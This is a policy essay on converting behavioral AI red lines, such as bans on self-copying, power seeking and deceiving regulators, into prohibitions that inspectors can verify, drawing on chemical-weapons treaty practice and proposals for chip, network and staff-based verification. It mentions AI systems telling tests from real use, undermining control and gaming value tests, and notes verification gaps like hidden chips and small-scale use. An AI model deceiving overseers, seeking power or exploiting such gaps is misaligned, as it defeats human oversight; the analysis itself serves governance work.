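# Turning Behavioral AI Red Lines into Prohibitions That Can Be Checked

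## The published red lines and what it takes to check a ban

An AI red line is an agreed limit on artificial intelligence that is meant to hold in all circumstances. Since 2023, scientists, former heads of state and campaign groups have asked governments to adopt such limits by international agreement. Some proposed lines limit what people do with AI, such as letting a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Others, called behavioral red lines, limit what an AI system itself does or can do, such as copying itself without permission or misleading the people who oversee it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) also applies this term to harmful uses by people.

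A behavioral red line is hard to turn into law because an inspector who visits an AI company can look at computers, files, records and staff, but cannot directly observe a model's disposition to deceive. What the inspector can look at depends on how companies build their models, and it changes from one stage of the work to the next.

### How a company builds and releases a model

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs that pass information through many layers of simple, connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection, and a large model has billions of weights. For practical purposes the weights are the model, since anyone with the weights file and enough computer chips can run it. A training program sets the weights by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them slightly to reduce the model's mistakes.

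Developers first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of what they consider harmful. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, typically by having it learn to predict the next piece of a text. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Engineers measure the scale of training as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, expressed in FLOP (floating-point operations).

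Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but does not reliably respond the way people want. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen material. They may show it examples of good answers, and they may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and the training program rewards those that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train many recent models to write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Fine-tuning takes much less computing than pre-training, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model further.

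A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers push it to perform, for instance by giving it tools and several attempts at finding flaws in software. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model behave harmfully. Such tests predict a model's behavior in use only imperfectly, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

The developer turns the model into a product by building a system around it, with a chat window, filters that block certain requests, and often tools that let the model browse the web or operate a computer. Employees may use the system before its public release, or without one. This is called internal deployment, and outsiders see very little of it. If the company releases the model, it can keep the weights on its own machines and let customers send in requests, which lets it watch for misuse and withdraw the model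 if necessary. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall such an open-weight model, and users can more easily remove its safeguards, the measures that stop or limit misuse of a dangerous capability.

### The Beijing list and its successors

The best-known list of behavioral red lines comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists and governance experts. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the series in October 2023. At the first meeting, near Oxford, participants recommended defining "clear red lines". According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they wanted any system that crossed one to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. Developers would have to show "to regulators'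 satisfaction" that their systems would not cross the lines, both before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training.

The second meeting supplied the lines. It took place in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024, and according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) its hosts were the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organization FAR.AI, and the Beijing Academy of AI. Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton were among those who signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It has five lines, which the signatories described as a non-exhaustive list:

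- No system should be able to make copies of itself, or make itself better, unless people have expressly approved the step and help to carry it out. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
- No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- No system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
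- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The last of these covers only deceiving overseers about the other dangers, not lying in general. It protects the rest of the list because, if a model can reliably mislead regulators, they cannot enforce the other red lines against it.

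To enforce the red lines, the signatories said governments should require developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. They also said countries should get access to global markets only if their domestic rules meet a common standard, which an international audit would check. Under most bans the authorities must find a breach, but IDAIS put "the onus" on developers "to convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed", and named rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to do it.

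This is demanding because the developer has to prove that a system will not behave in a certain way in the future, and someone has to decide whether the proof is convincing. Of the three kinds of evidence, developers routinely produce only evaluations for large models today, so in practice the Beijing lines rely on testing. The signatories also considered the lines unready for use, and called for methods to "operationalize" them before any meaningful risk of a crossing arose.

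The Venice meeting in September 2024 set out to develop such methods. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes it as a search for concrete proposals to keep anyone from breaching the Beijing lines. In response, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes a two-step process. Authorities would first set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability indicating that a model may cross a red line or come close to one. A model below the thresholds would then need only limited testing, while the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, which the signatories defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records, and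 monitoring would continue after release.

The Venice signatories wrote that testing can alert people to risks but gives only a "coarse-grained understanding of a model", which is not enough to guarantee the safety of an advanced system. They also asked for research into ways of checking safety claims without exposing secrets, so that states could confirm a developer's test results and perhaps, one day, each other's compliance. The possible methods they listed were outside audits, software that records what a company has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

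By its Shanghai meeting of July 22 to 25, 2025, the group was calling for the red lines themselves to be "verifiable." The organizers' summary, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists three demands: safety assurance from developers, research into systems that are safe by design, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Much of this repeated earlier statements, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the text. Those earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already show both the ability and the propensity to undermine their creators' efforts at control.

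The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, took a different approach. Its statement, reproduced in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), does not use the phrase "red line". The signatories focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse, where they saw the nearest danger. For cyberattacks, they asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds, backed by a legal compact, that would trigger testing before deployment and a delay in release. For biology, they proposed tiers of oversight modeled on laboratory safety levels, with early access for the authorities, "so consequential judgements are not left to developers alone".

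In each statement, someone must be persuaded: the regulator in 2023, the scientific community in Venice, and in London an authority that shares the decision with the company. The scientists who drew the red lines never claimed that an inspector could enforce them just by looking.

### The Global Call

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* introduced the idea to the wider public. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it on September 22, 2025, as world leaders gathered for the United Nations General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science.

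The Call is a short text that warns of engineered pandemics, mass disinformation, unemployment and loss of human control. It says that an agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" is necessary and urges governments to reach one by the end of 2026, with the lines "operational" and robust means of enforcement in place. It names no specific red line, so its signatories asked for prohibitions but left others to decide what to prohibit.

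Specific lines appear only in the list of frequently asked questions on the campaign's website. The organizers preface them with a note that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and that scientists and diplomats will have to define them. They add that the answers may not reflect every signatory's views. The examples come in two groups. Those on uses cover nuclear command, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and social scoring, machines that pass for human, the safety of children, and superhuman persuasion aimed at whole populations. Those on behaviors number four:

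- the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure by cyberattack;
- the deployment of systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction;
- the development and deployment of systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization;
- the development of systems that people cannot shut down at once if they lose meaningful control.

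Three of the four overlap with the Beijing list, and the fourth, a duty to be able to shut a system down, is an addition. Power seeking and deception of overseers are on the Beijing list but not among the four. The organizers say that six areas of concern came up independently at each of their workshops in the first months after the launch. Neither power seeking nor deception has its own heading among those six, though "loss of control" could cover both. Anyone drafting a ban on power seeking or on deceiving regulators therefore has to start from the Beijing list and cannot cite the Global Call as authority.

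The organizers are clearer about enforcement. A treaty would set common rules, and national regulators would license and audit advanced systems and punish violations. An international technical body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would develop auditing methods and independently check compliance.

### What an inspector would need

Verification is the process by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping a rule. A railway without ticket barriers, for example, sends inspectors through some of its trains. They miss most journeys but check enough of them for the railway to know roughly how many people are paying. Arms inspectors can also gain only this kind of confidence, and how much they gain from a given effort depends heavily on how the rule is worded.

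A facial prohibition is a ban whose breach is plain from the activity itself, with no inquiry into purpose or degree of danger. A swimming pool's ban on glass bottles is an example. A lifeguard who sees a bottle knows the rule has been broken, even if the owner was being careful. A ban on "rough play" requires judgment, which for inspection means a decision on which two competent observers with the same facts could differ. Two good lifeguards watching the same game may well disagree about whether to blow the whistle.

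Lawmakers often avoid the need for judgment by basing a rule on a proxy, something observable that stands in for the behavior they want to prevent. The limit on alcohol in a driver's blood is a familiar example. The harm is dangerous driving, but police measure alcohol because they can do it at the roadside in a minute. As a result, the limit catches some people who would have got home safely and misses drivers who are sober but half asleep.

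The choice between judgment and proxy is unusually stark for AI. An inspector who obtains a model's weights has a file of billions of numbers, and no current method lets anyone simply read off from it whether the model would mislead a regulator or help design a pathogen. Inspectors can run the model and test it, which comes closest to checking what the red lines prohibit, but someone must choose the tests, decide how hard to try to elicit the prohibited behavior, and say what result is bad enough. They can also examine what developers do: the data they train on, the methods and computing power they use, the protections they install, and when they release the model. Much of this leaves records, and a ban on some of it could be facial. But every such ban would rest on a proxy, so a developer might comply fully and still produce a model that does what the red line forbids.

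The difference matters most between governments that distrust each other. Rival states can accept an inspector's finding about whether a certain file was on a certain server, but they will find it much harder to accept the other side's opinion that a model is too persuasive or too inclined to seek power. Anyone drafting such a treaty therefore has to decide, for each red line, whether it can become a ban on activity that an inspector can observe or needs a test that relies on judgment.

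## Reading a red line for what an inspector could observe

The first step in turning a red line into a rule is to ask whom its wording binds, what it forbids, at what stage of a model's life it applies, and which of its words require judgment to apply. None of the Beijing lines is clear on all four points.

A red line can forbid four kinds of thing, which drafters easily confuse. A law on dangerous dogs, for example, could forbid breeding dogs for fighting, which is an activity. It could forbid keeping any dog strong enough to kill an adult, which is a capability that many gentle dogs have. It could punish the owner whenever a dog bites, which is a behavior, or only when someone is hospitalized, which is an outcome.

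For AI, the activity is something a developer does, such as training on certain data or releasing a model, and it usually leaves records. A capability is something the model could do, and people find it only if someone tests for it well. Behavior in use is what the model actually does, and an inspector may find traces of it in logs if the company keeps them. An outcome, such as a power cut, is often the easiest to see, but by then the harm has happened, and investigators may not be able to trace the harm to a particular model.

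A few words can change whether a red line prohibits an ability, a behavior or a human action. IDAIS wrote that no system should "be able to" copy itself without approval, so a system that could do so but never does would still cross the line. The same system would comply with the World Economic Forum article's version, under which systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". The organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would prohibit people from developing or deploying a system with this ability. Even specialists blur the difference. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) omits "be able to" when it quotes the IDAIS line in its introduction, but includes the words in the question prepared for interviewees.

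Read this way, the five Beijing lines and three of the Global Call organizers' examples come out as follows.

| Line | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Stage | Words that need judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS: copying and self-improvement | Nobody named | A capability: copying or improving itself without human approval and help | None given | "improve", "similar or greater abilities", "assistance" |
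| IDAIS: power seeking | Nobody named | A behavior: acting to gain power | Whenever the system acts | "unduly", "power and influence" |
| IDAIS: weapons | Nobody named | An outcome: people become better able to design weapons of mass destruction | None given, though the effect comes with use | "substantially" |
| IDAIS: cyberattacks | Nobody named | A capability: carrying out damaging attacks alone | None given | "autonomously", "serious", "equivalent" |
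| IDAIS: deception | Nobody named | A capability: misleading designers or regulators about the other four dangers | None given | "consistently", "misunderstand" |
| Global Call: weapons | Whoever deploys the system | An activity: deploying a system that helps develop weapons of mass destruction | Deployment | "facilitate" |
| Global Call: cyber | Whoever releases the agent | An activity: releasing an agent able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Release | "uncontrolled", "disrupting", "critical" |
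| Global Call: termination | Whoever develops the system | An activity: developing a system that people cannot shut down after losing control of it | Development | "immediately", "meaningful" |

The grammatical subject of every Beijing line is the AI system, but no court can fine a model, so a law would have to name a person or company. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, which suggests naming the developer, but that leaves out a customer who fine-tunes an open-weight model or a firm that connects one to a bank's computers. The lines also don't say which stage of development they apply to. An ability can emerge halfway through training, and on a strict reading the developer would then be in breach before anyone had run a test.

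The Beijing weapons line is also unclear about who would be violating a treaty. It says that no system should increase people's ability to design such weapons "or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention", which could refer to violations by the system or by the people it helps. The second reading makes more sense because those treaties bind states, but a drafter would have to state it explicitly.

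The Global Call examples start from human actions, which makes them easier to inspect. An inspector can establish whether and when a company released a model. It is harder to establish whether the model belongs to the forbidden class, because the organizers describe that class by what its members can do. For the red line on termination, an inspector could order a shutdown and time it, but this would test a system that is still under control, while the red line concerns a system that no longer is.

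The organizers have since tried to make the cyber example more specific. They say it covers at least three things: mass scams that novices could run to steal passwords "at scale"; attacks that an AI carries out alone from start to finish against "hardened" infrastructure; and the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws at a rate that "systematically outpaces" repairs. This tells a developer much more about what the organizers fear, but two inspectors could still disagree about what counts as "at scale," "hardened" or "systematically outpaces."

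Some of these words are easier to replace than others. Negotiators could turn "serious" losses into a sum of money, "immediately" into a number of seconds and "consistently" into a share of test runs. The figures would be somewhat arbitrary, but once everyone had agreed on them, an inspector could apply them without asking what the drafters meant. "Substantially" is harder to replace because it needs a measurement of its own. Negotiators could replace "uncontrolled" with a description of forbidden kinds of release, such as "publishing the weights, or giving access to customers whose identity the developer has not checked". An inspector can record both as facts, though the new wording no longer covers a stolen model.

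"Unduly" is the hardest word to check. Suppose a company has an AI agent run its website, and the agent rents more servers. The agent is doing its job if traffic has doubled, but it may be seeking power if traffic is flat and it is running something of its own on the new machines. The rental invoice looks the same in both cases, so an inspector has to know what the company asked for and how much freedom it meant to give the agent.

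### Clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality

In the World Economic Forum article, Stuart Russell and eight other members of the Forum's council on the future of AI say red lines should have three properties. The first is clarity, which means the forbidden behavior is well defined and measurable. The second is obvious unacceptability, which means a violation does severe harm and clearly falls outside what society accepts. The third is universality, which means the line holds across contexts, places and times. They also think a red line should be hard to comply with, "well beyond simple output filters", because its purpose is partly to force better safety engineering. That last requirement is in tension with easy inspection, since whether a company has installed a filter is about the simplest thing an inspector could check.

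In their World Economic Forum article, Russell and his coauthors list nine possible red lines and admit that some fail their own criteria. Bans on defamation and discrimination would not be universal, because defamation law and the groups protected by discrimination law differ between countries. Hardly anyone disputes that helping a terrorist build a weapon of mass destruction is unacceptable, but they concede that a ban on advising about such weapons is hard to define, because whether advice really helps depends on what the user already knows and means to do with it.

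A microbiologist would learn nothing new from a page on keeping a bacterial culture alive, but the same page could give someone who wants to spread disease the one step they had failed at. An inspector with complete logs could read every word the model wrote and still not know which of the two had received it. A rule on weapons advice must therefore either take the user into account, which requires someone to judge intent and expertise, or forbid certain content to everyone, including the microbiologist. Testers can also measure uplift, the average amount a model helps people of a given background, but that measurement describes a group of test subjects rather than any one conversation.

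### Whether a concrete line still tracks the danger

Many AI researchers doubt that precise wording would solve the problem. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, after inviting 182. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so previously, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews were about AI systems that automate AI research, and the question on red lines was specifically about that danger. An optional question asked about a treaty barring AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously, so some answers bear directly on the first Beijing line.

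The participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw practical difficulties. Almost all favored transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, and five clearly preferred these to fixed thresholds. The sample was not random, and the researchers used an AI model to sort the transcripts by position. They also defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments, which is looser than a ban. The study is therefore more useful for the participants' reasons than for the number on each side.

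A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit argued that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes roughly what people fear, but nobody can measure it. A score on a particular benchmark is measurable, but a safe model might reach it and a dangerous one might not. Other participants objected that compliance would be very hard to check, or that a line drawn too early would block useful work while one drawn too late would be worthless.

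Lee (2026), in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, proposes red lines based on how AI models rank values. Lee had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of values, such as security and fairness, in thousands of invented situations, then used the choices to calculate how each model ranked ten values. One proposed red line is that power must not appear in a model's top five. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test, so this is far easier to check than a ban on "unduly" increasing power. All seven models ranked power ninth or tenth. But Lee acknowledges that the link between these rankings and what models do when they answer freely still needs to be validated. Until it is, a regulator can learn little from a pass about whether a model would seek power, and a developer could train a model to give the right answers.

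Supporters of red lines can accept much of this and still want them, because a concrete line can be worth having even if it misses part of the danger. A former researcher at a leading AI company called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule will be wrong in some cases, but everyone can see what it requires, whereas a company can reinterpret a vague rule each time it builds a stronger model. The organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, and Russell and his coauthors never meant theirs to cover every kind of bad behavior.

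That reply is persuasive only if something else covers what the red line misses. Otherwise a company could pass every check and point to the result as proof of safety. Chemical weapons law addresses this problem by keeping a broad ban in force alongside a narrow list.

### The ban and the lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees it. Under Article II, in the text published by the OPCW, any toxic chemical or ingredient for making one is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, gives the example of chlorine, which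 has ordinary uses but is a chemical weapon when someone releases it to kill people. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, and it covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

Applying a rule about purpose takes a great deal of judgment, and inspectors could not get far if they had to work out every chemical company's intentions. The treaty therefore adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons or are at high risk of such use, and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Industry may make Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. The schedules identify the chemicals that inspectors will check, and the annex states that they are not a definition of chemical weapons.

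Whether a factory is subject to inspection depends on how much of a chemical it handles. The treaty's verification rules, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, provide for inspection of sites that handle more than 10 kilograms a year of a specially marked Schedule 2 chemical, 1 tonne of the others in part A of the schedule, or 10 tonnes of those in part B. NACWC, the Indian authority that administers the treaty, gives the Schedule 3 inspection threshold as 200 tonnes in *Thresholds*, while the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) guidance requires sites to declare planned production above 30 tonnes. Some plants that make no listed chemical must also file declarations, since they could switch to making something more dangerous. NACWC gives the threshold for these plants as 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus,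 sulfur or fluorine.

According to UK government guidance (2016), inspectors' main task is to check that the site's declaration is accurate and that its activities are consistent with the treaty. Comparing a declared tonnage with tanks and shipping records takes skill, but two competent inspectors should reach much the same figure without first having to decide what the factory's owners intend.

The history of Novichok shows why the treaty needs both parts. The Soviet Union developed this nerve agent during the Cold War, but it was still missing from the schedules in 2018, when attackers used it to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. It was still a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion. Russia at first objected to a proposal to list it, then changed its position after other states accepted a Russian proposal to add further chemicals, according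 to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Member states approved the additions in November 2019, and Chemistry World reported that they were the first since 1997. They took effect on June 7, 2020 (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019). Listing brought Novichok under the rules on declaration and inspection, after 23 years in which only the broad ban had covered it.

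### What an AI list would have to contain

An AI treaty built the same way would keep a red line, such as the one on weapons, as its broad ban and attach a list for inspectors. The entries could be datasets, training methods, amounts of training compute or scores on named tests. Each entry would have to be precise enough for an inspector to recognize it in a company's records. It would also need one level above which the company must declare it and another at which inspectors may visit. States would need criteria for adding entries and a quick way to agree on additions.

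Writing the entries would be harder than in chemistry. A compound has a fixed structure that a laboratory can identify from a sample, and one formula in the schedules can cover a whole family of related compounds, which is how states had declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals by the end of 2023, according to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*. Computer files have no identifier as dependable. An inspector can identify an exact copy of a dataset by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, but changing a single comma changes the code. There is also no formula that covers all the models that can design a pathogen.

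Quantity is also weaker evidence for AI than for chemicals. Ten tonnes of a nerve agent ingredient is hard to explain as laboratory stock, but a developer needs only one copy of a model's weights and can easily make a thousand more. The nearest equivalent to tonnage is computing power, which measures the effort that went into a model rather than its purpose. There may also be few candidates for an AI Schedule 1, because dangerous abilities often have good uses. For example, the skill that lets a model break into a hospital's network also lets it find the security flaw for the hospital to fix.

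The list would also have to change quickly. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the IDAIS scientists, at their London meeting in 2026, expected people with minimal technical skill to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. Even after the attack in England, listing Novichok took about two years.

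AI is already making the chemical lists less reliable. An expert group reported in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons may be just as lethal but fall outside current controls. AI tools that work backward from a molecule to its ingredients might also find ways to make a known weapon from unlisted chemicals. The group proposed using the same tools to find these "blind spots" first, and recommended that the OPCW draw up a list of signs that someone is misusing AI, such as unusual patterns of questions on chemical design platforms, anonymous access for sensitive requests, and rapid work on new ingredients. The Global Call's organizers suggest that red lines could be based on such work. As they stand, however, the signs are better suited to alerting the authorities than to defining a breach, because deciding what counts as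 "unusual" takes judgment and a chemist with an innocent project could show several of the signs.

A purpose test also suits some red lines much better than others. It could work for weapons, where a treaty might forbid building or supplying an AI system to help make them, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids producing or supplying chlorine for use as a weapon. But a developer may produce a model that deceives regulators or seeks power even though no one at the company wants it to. Since there would be no human purpose to forbid, a broad ban on those two behaviors would have to apply to what the model does.

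## Choosing between a ban on training and a ban on deployment

After deciding what a red line forbids, a drafter must decide at what stage the ban applies. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* varies its wording across its behavioral examples, so the bans apply at different stages. Read literally, the weapons example covers only "deployment", so a company could train a model that can help design nerve agents and keep it on its servers for years. The shutdown example covers "development", so a company would be in breach as soon as it built the system, even if nobody ever used it.

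### What each ban catches and misses

A training ban takes effect before the dangerous ability exists, so there is no model with that ability to steal or misuse. It also reaches further than a ban on any single product. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model gets its capabilities in training and that every system built on it inherits them.

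A ban on training is difficult to apply because developers may not know what a training run will produce. A company that sets out to make a better programming assistant may find weeks later that the model can also break into networks. If the law forbids "training a model that can break into networks", the company has to guess before training whether it will break the law, and an inspector who arrives on the first day has no trained model to test.

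Drafters can write a training ban around inputs the company knows in advance, such as certain data, certain training methods or more than a set amount of compute. They can also require tests during the run, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests, and order the company to stop if a prohibited ability appears. But by then a partly trained model with that ability already exists, and someone must decide whether the company has to delete it. A training ban also does not cover models that companies finished training before it took effect.

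A deployment ban can be based on tests of a finished model. Regulators could refuse to authorize a release until the company had run more tests, added safeguards or fine-tuned the model again. Harmless models would pass, and researchers could keep experimenting. But the weights of a model that failed would still be on the company's servers, where a thief could copy them, employees could use them, and future managers could decide to release them.

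Many governments can regulate only deployment. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer and so cannot regulate training, the stage where a model gets its capabilities. Prohibitions there concern what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. Schwab and colleagues also warn that duties at one stage cannot simply replace duties at the other. A treaty that bans training therefore depends heavily on the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

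### What an outsider could observe

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at the think tank RAND, set out how an outsider could check either kind of ban. They assume that companies and governments would declare, in confidence, which large groups of AI chips they own and what they use them for. The declarations would include model weights, data and code, and special technology would let inspectors run tests on this material without being able to take it away. Inspectors would then have to confirm four things:

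- The declarations are accurate, so the company really did train this model on this data, or really did use it to produce these outputs.
- The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires, such as a low enough score on a test of dangerous abilities.
- The declared chips are not doing any large undeclared work.
- Nobody has a large hidden stock of chips.

A violator needs to get around only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as the weakest one. The obvious way to cheat a training ban is to leave the run out of the declaration, so enforcing the ban depends mainly on the last two checks. Enforcing a deployment ban on a model that everyone knows about depends more on testing the model's properties.

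Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Early versions exist, but are probably open to hacking |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Needs research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
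| Sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, while trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations in confidence | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies gather evidence | Already exists |

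The layers that could work soonest all depend on people. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could limit a secret project to a few carefully chosen employees, and fewer people will need to know about it as AI takes over more of the engineering.

The technical layers have other weaknesses. Individual researchers with little money have broken the hardware security of leading companies several times, and engineers often cannot repair flaws in finished chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million high-end chips would cost $120 billion.

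Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also found that most technical methods need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often take their place. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They also describe a way to restrict training while still allowing use. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a small group can answer users' questions while sending out little more than text. If inspectors restricted the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, a data center could keep running existing models but could not easily train new ones. This would probably take only minor changes to existing technology.

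Inspectors could also try to recognize training from a data center's pattern of activity, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this becomes less accurate when a developer splits the work among several providers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a network monitoring method that records the data entering and leaving a group of chips. This would help inspectors check whether declarations are accurate and complete, but it does not address whether the declared work is allowed.

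### Why small-scale activity escapes

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Inspectors would rely on samples and estimates, so a small violation could fall within the margin of error. For example, they might be able to confirm that 90 percent of a model's training data follows a rule, but not that all of it does. Closer checks would also intrude on small businesses and perhaps on people's home computers.

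This limit weakens deployment bans more than training bans. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but running one copy takes far fewer, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be dangerous even without large-scale use. They think chip features and network taps might eventually cover small-scale use of leading models, but the other layers probably would not.

Training bans will become harder to check as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that the search for hidden chips will fail first. Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the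 rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, have no known owner. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while others prepare defenses, and do not expect it to hold back a given ability forever.

Compute limits and test scores are proxies for harm. Baker and colleagues stress that confirming them does not show that the rule prevents the harm that worried its drafters, and even perfect verification would not change this. This matters in negotiations because a state may offer to accept a rule precisely because it is easy to check and imposes little burden.

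### Use inside the company

Delaney writes in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them to the public. If a treaty defines deployment as public release, its ban on deployment will not cover any of this use. Companies may also remove safeguards from internal models and give them access that no customer would get, such as permission to change the company's code or start training runs.

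Existing and proposed rules differ on whether they cover AI systems that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those it builds solely for scientific research. The California and New York laws mention internal use but leave terms such as "extensively" undefined. A proposed US federal law provides for enforcement only when a company releases a system externally.

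Inspectors can also use a model's public release to decide when to test it. Internal models have no release date, and engineers may change them continually, so test results can soon be outdated. Regulators may not even know an internal model exists, because no customers or outside researchers can report on it.

Training and use can also overlap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its employees widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of the model's development. A ban that began when training ended would have come too late to prevent that use. The paper defines an internally deployed model as one that does tasks that shape the company's AI research or infrastructure, whether or not customers can also use it, so a company cannot escape the definition by giving a few outsiders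 access.

An inspector could check some of the disclosures proposed for companies, including how many employees have access to the model, what share of computing goes to internal use, and how long the model works without human direction. Deciding how much independence is too much would take judgment.

A drafter who wants to cover the whole period from development through deployment could borrow wording from California's SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as quoted in Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), covers a developer's "development, storage, use or deployment" of a model. Including storage extends the definition to a model that sits unused on a server.

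### Publishing the weights

It is easy to prove that a model's weights have been published, because anyone can download the file and compare its digital fingerprint with that of the declared model. But an inspector who finds a forbidden model online can do almost nothing about it. Scher and Thiergart argue that monitoring how people use a model requires knowing about every copy, and they suggest keeping the weights inside closely watched data centers. Neither is possible after publication, and many of the people who download the model will use too few chips for inspectors to notice.

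Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, so a deployment ban needs a separate, stricter check before publication. In this check, testers fine-tune the model and try to remove its safeguards, as its future users could.

Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them, so a deployment ban also needs to require developers to protect the weights of models that fail. California already requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, according to the National Law Review. An inspector can check that a company has published this description, but it takes expert judgment to decide whether the protection would stop a foreign intelligence service.

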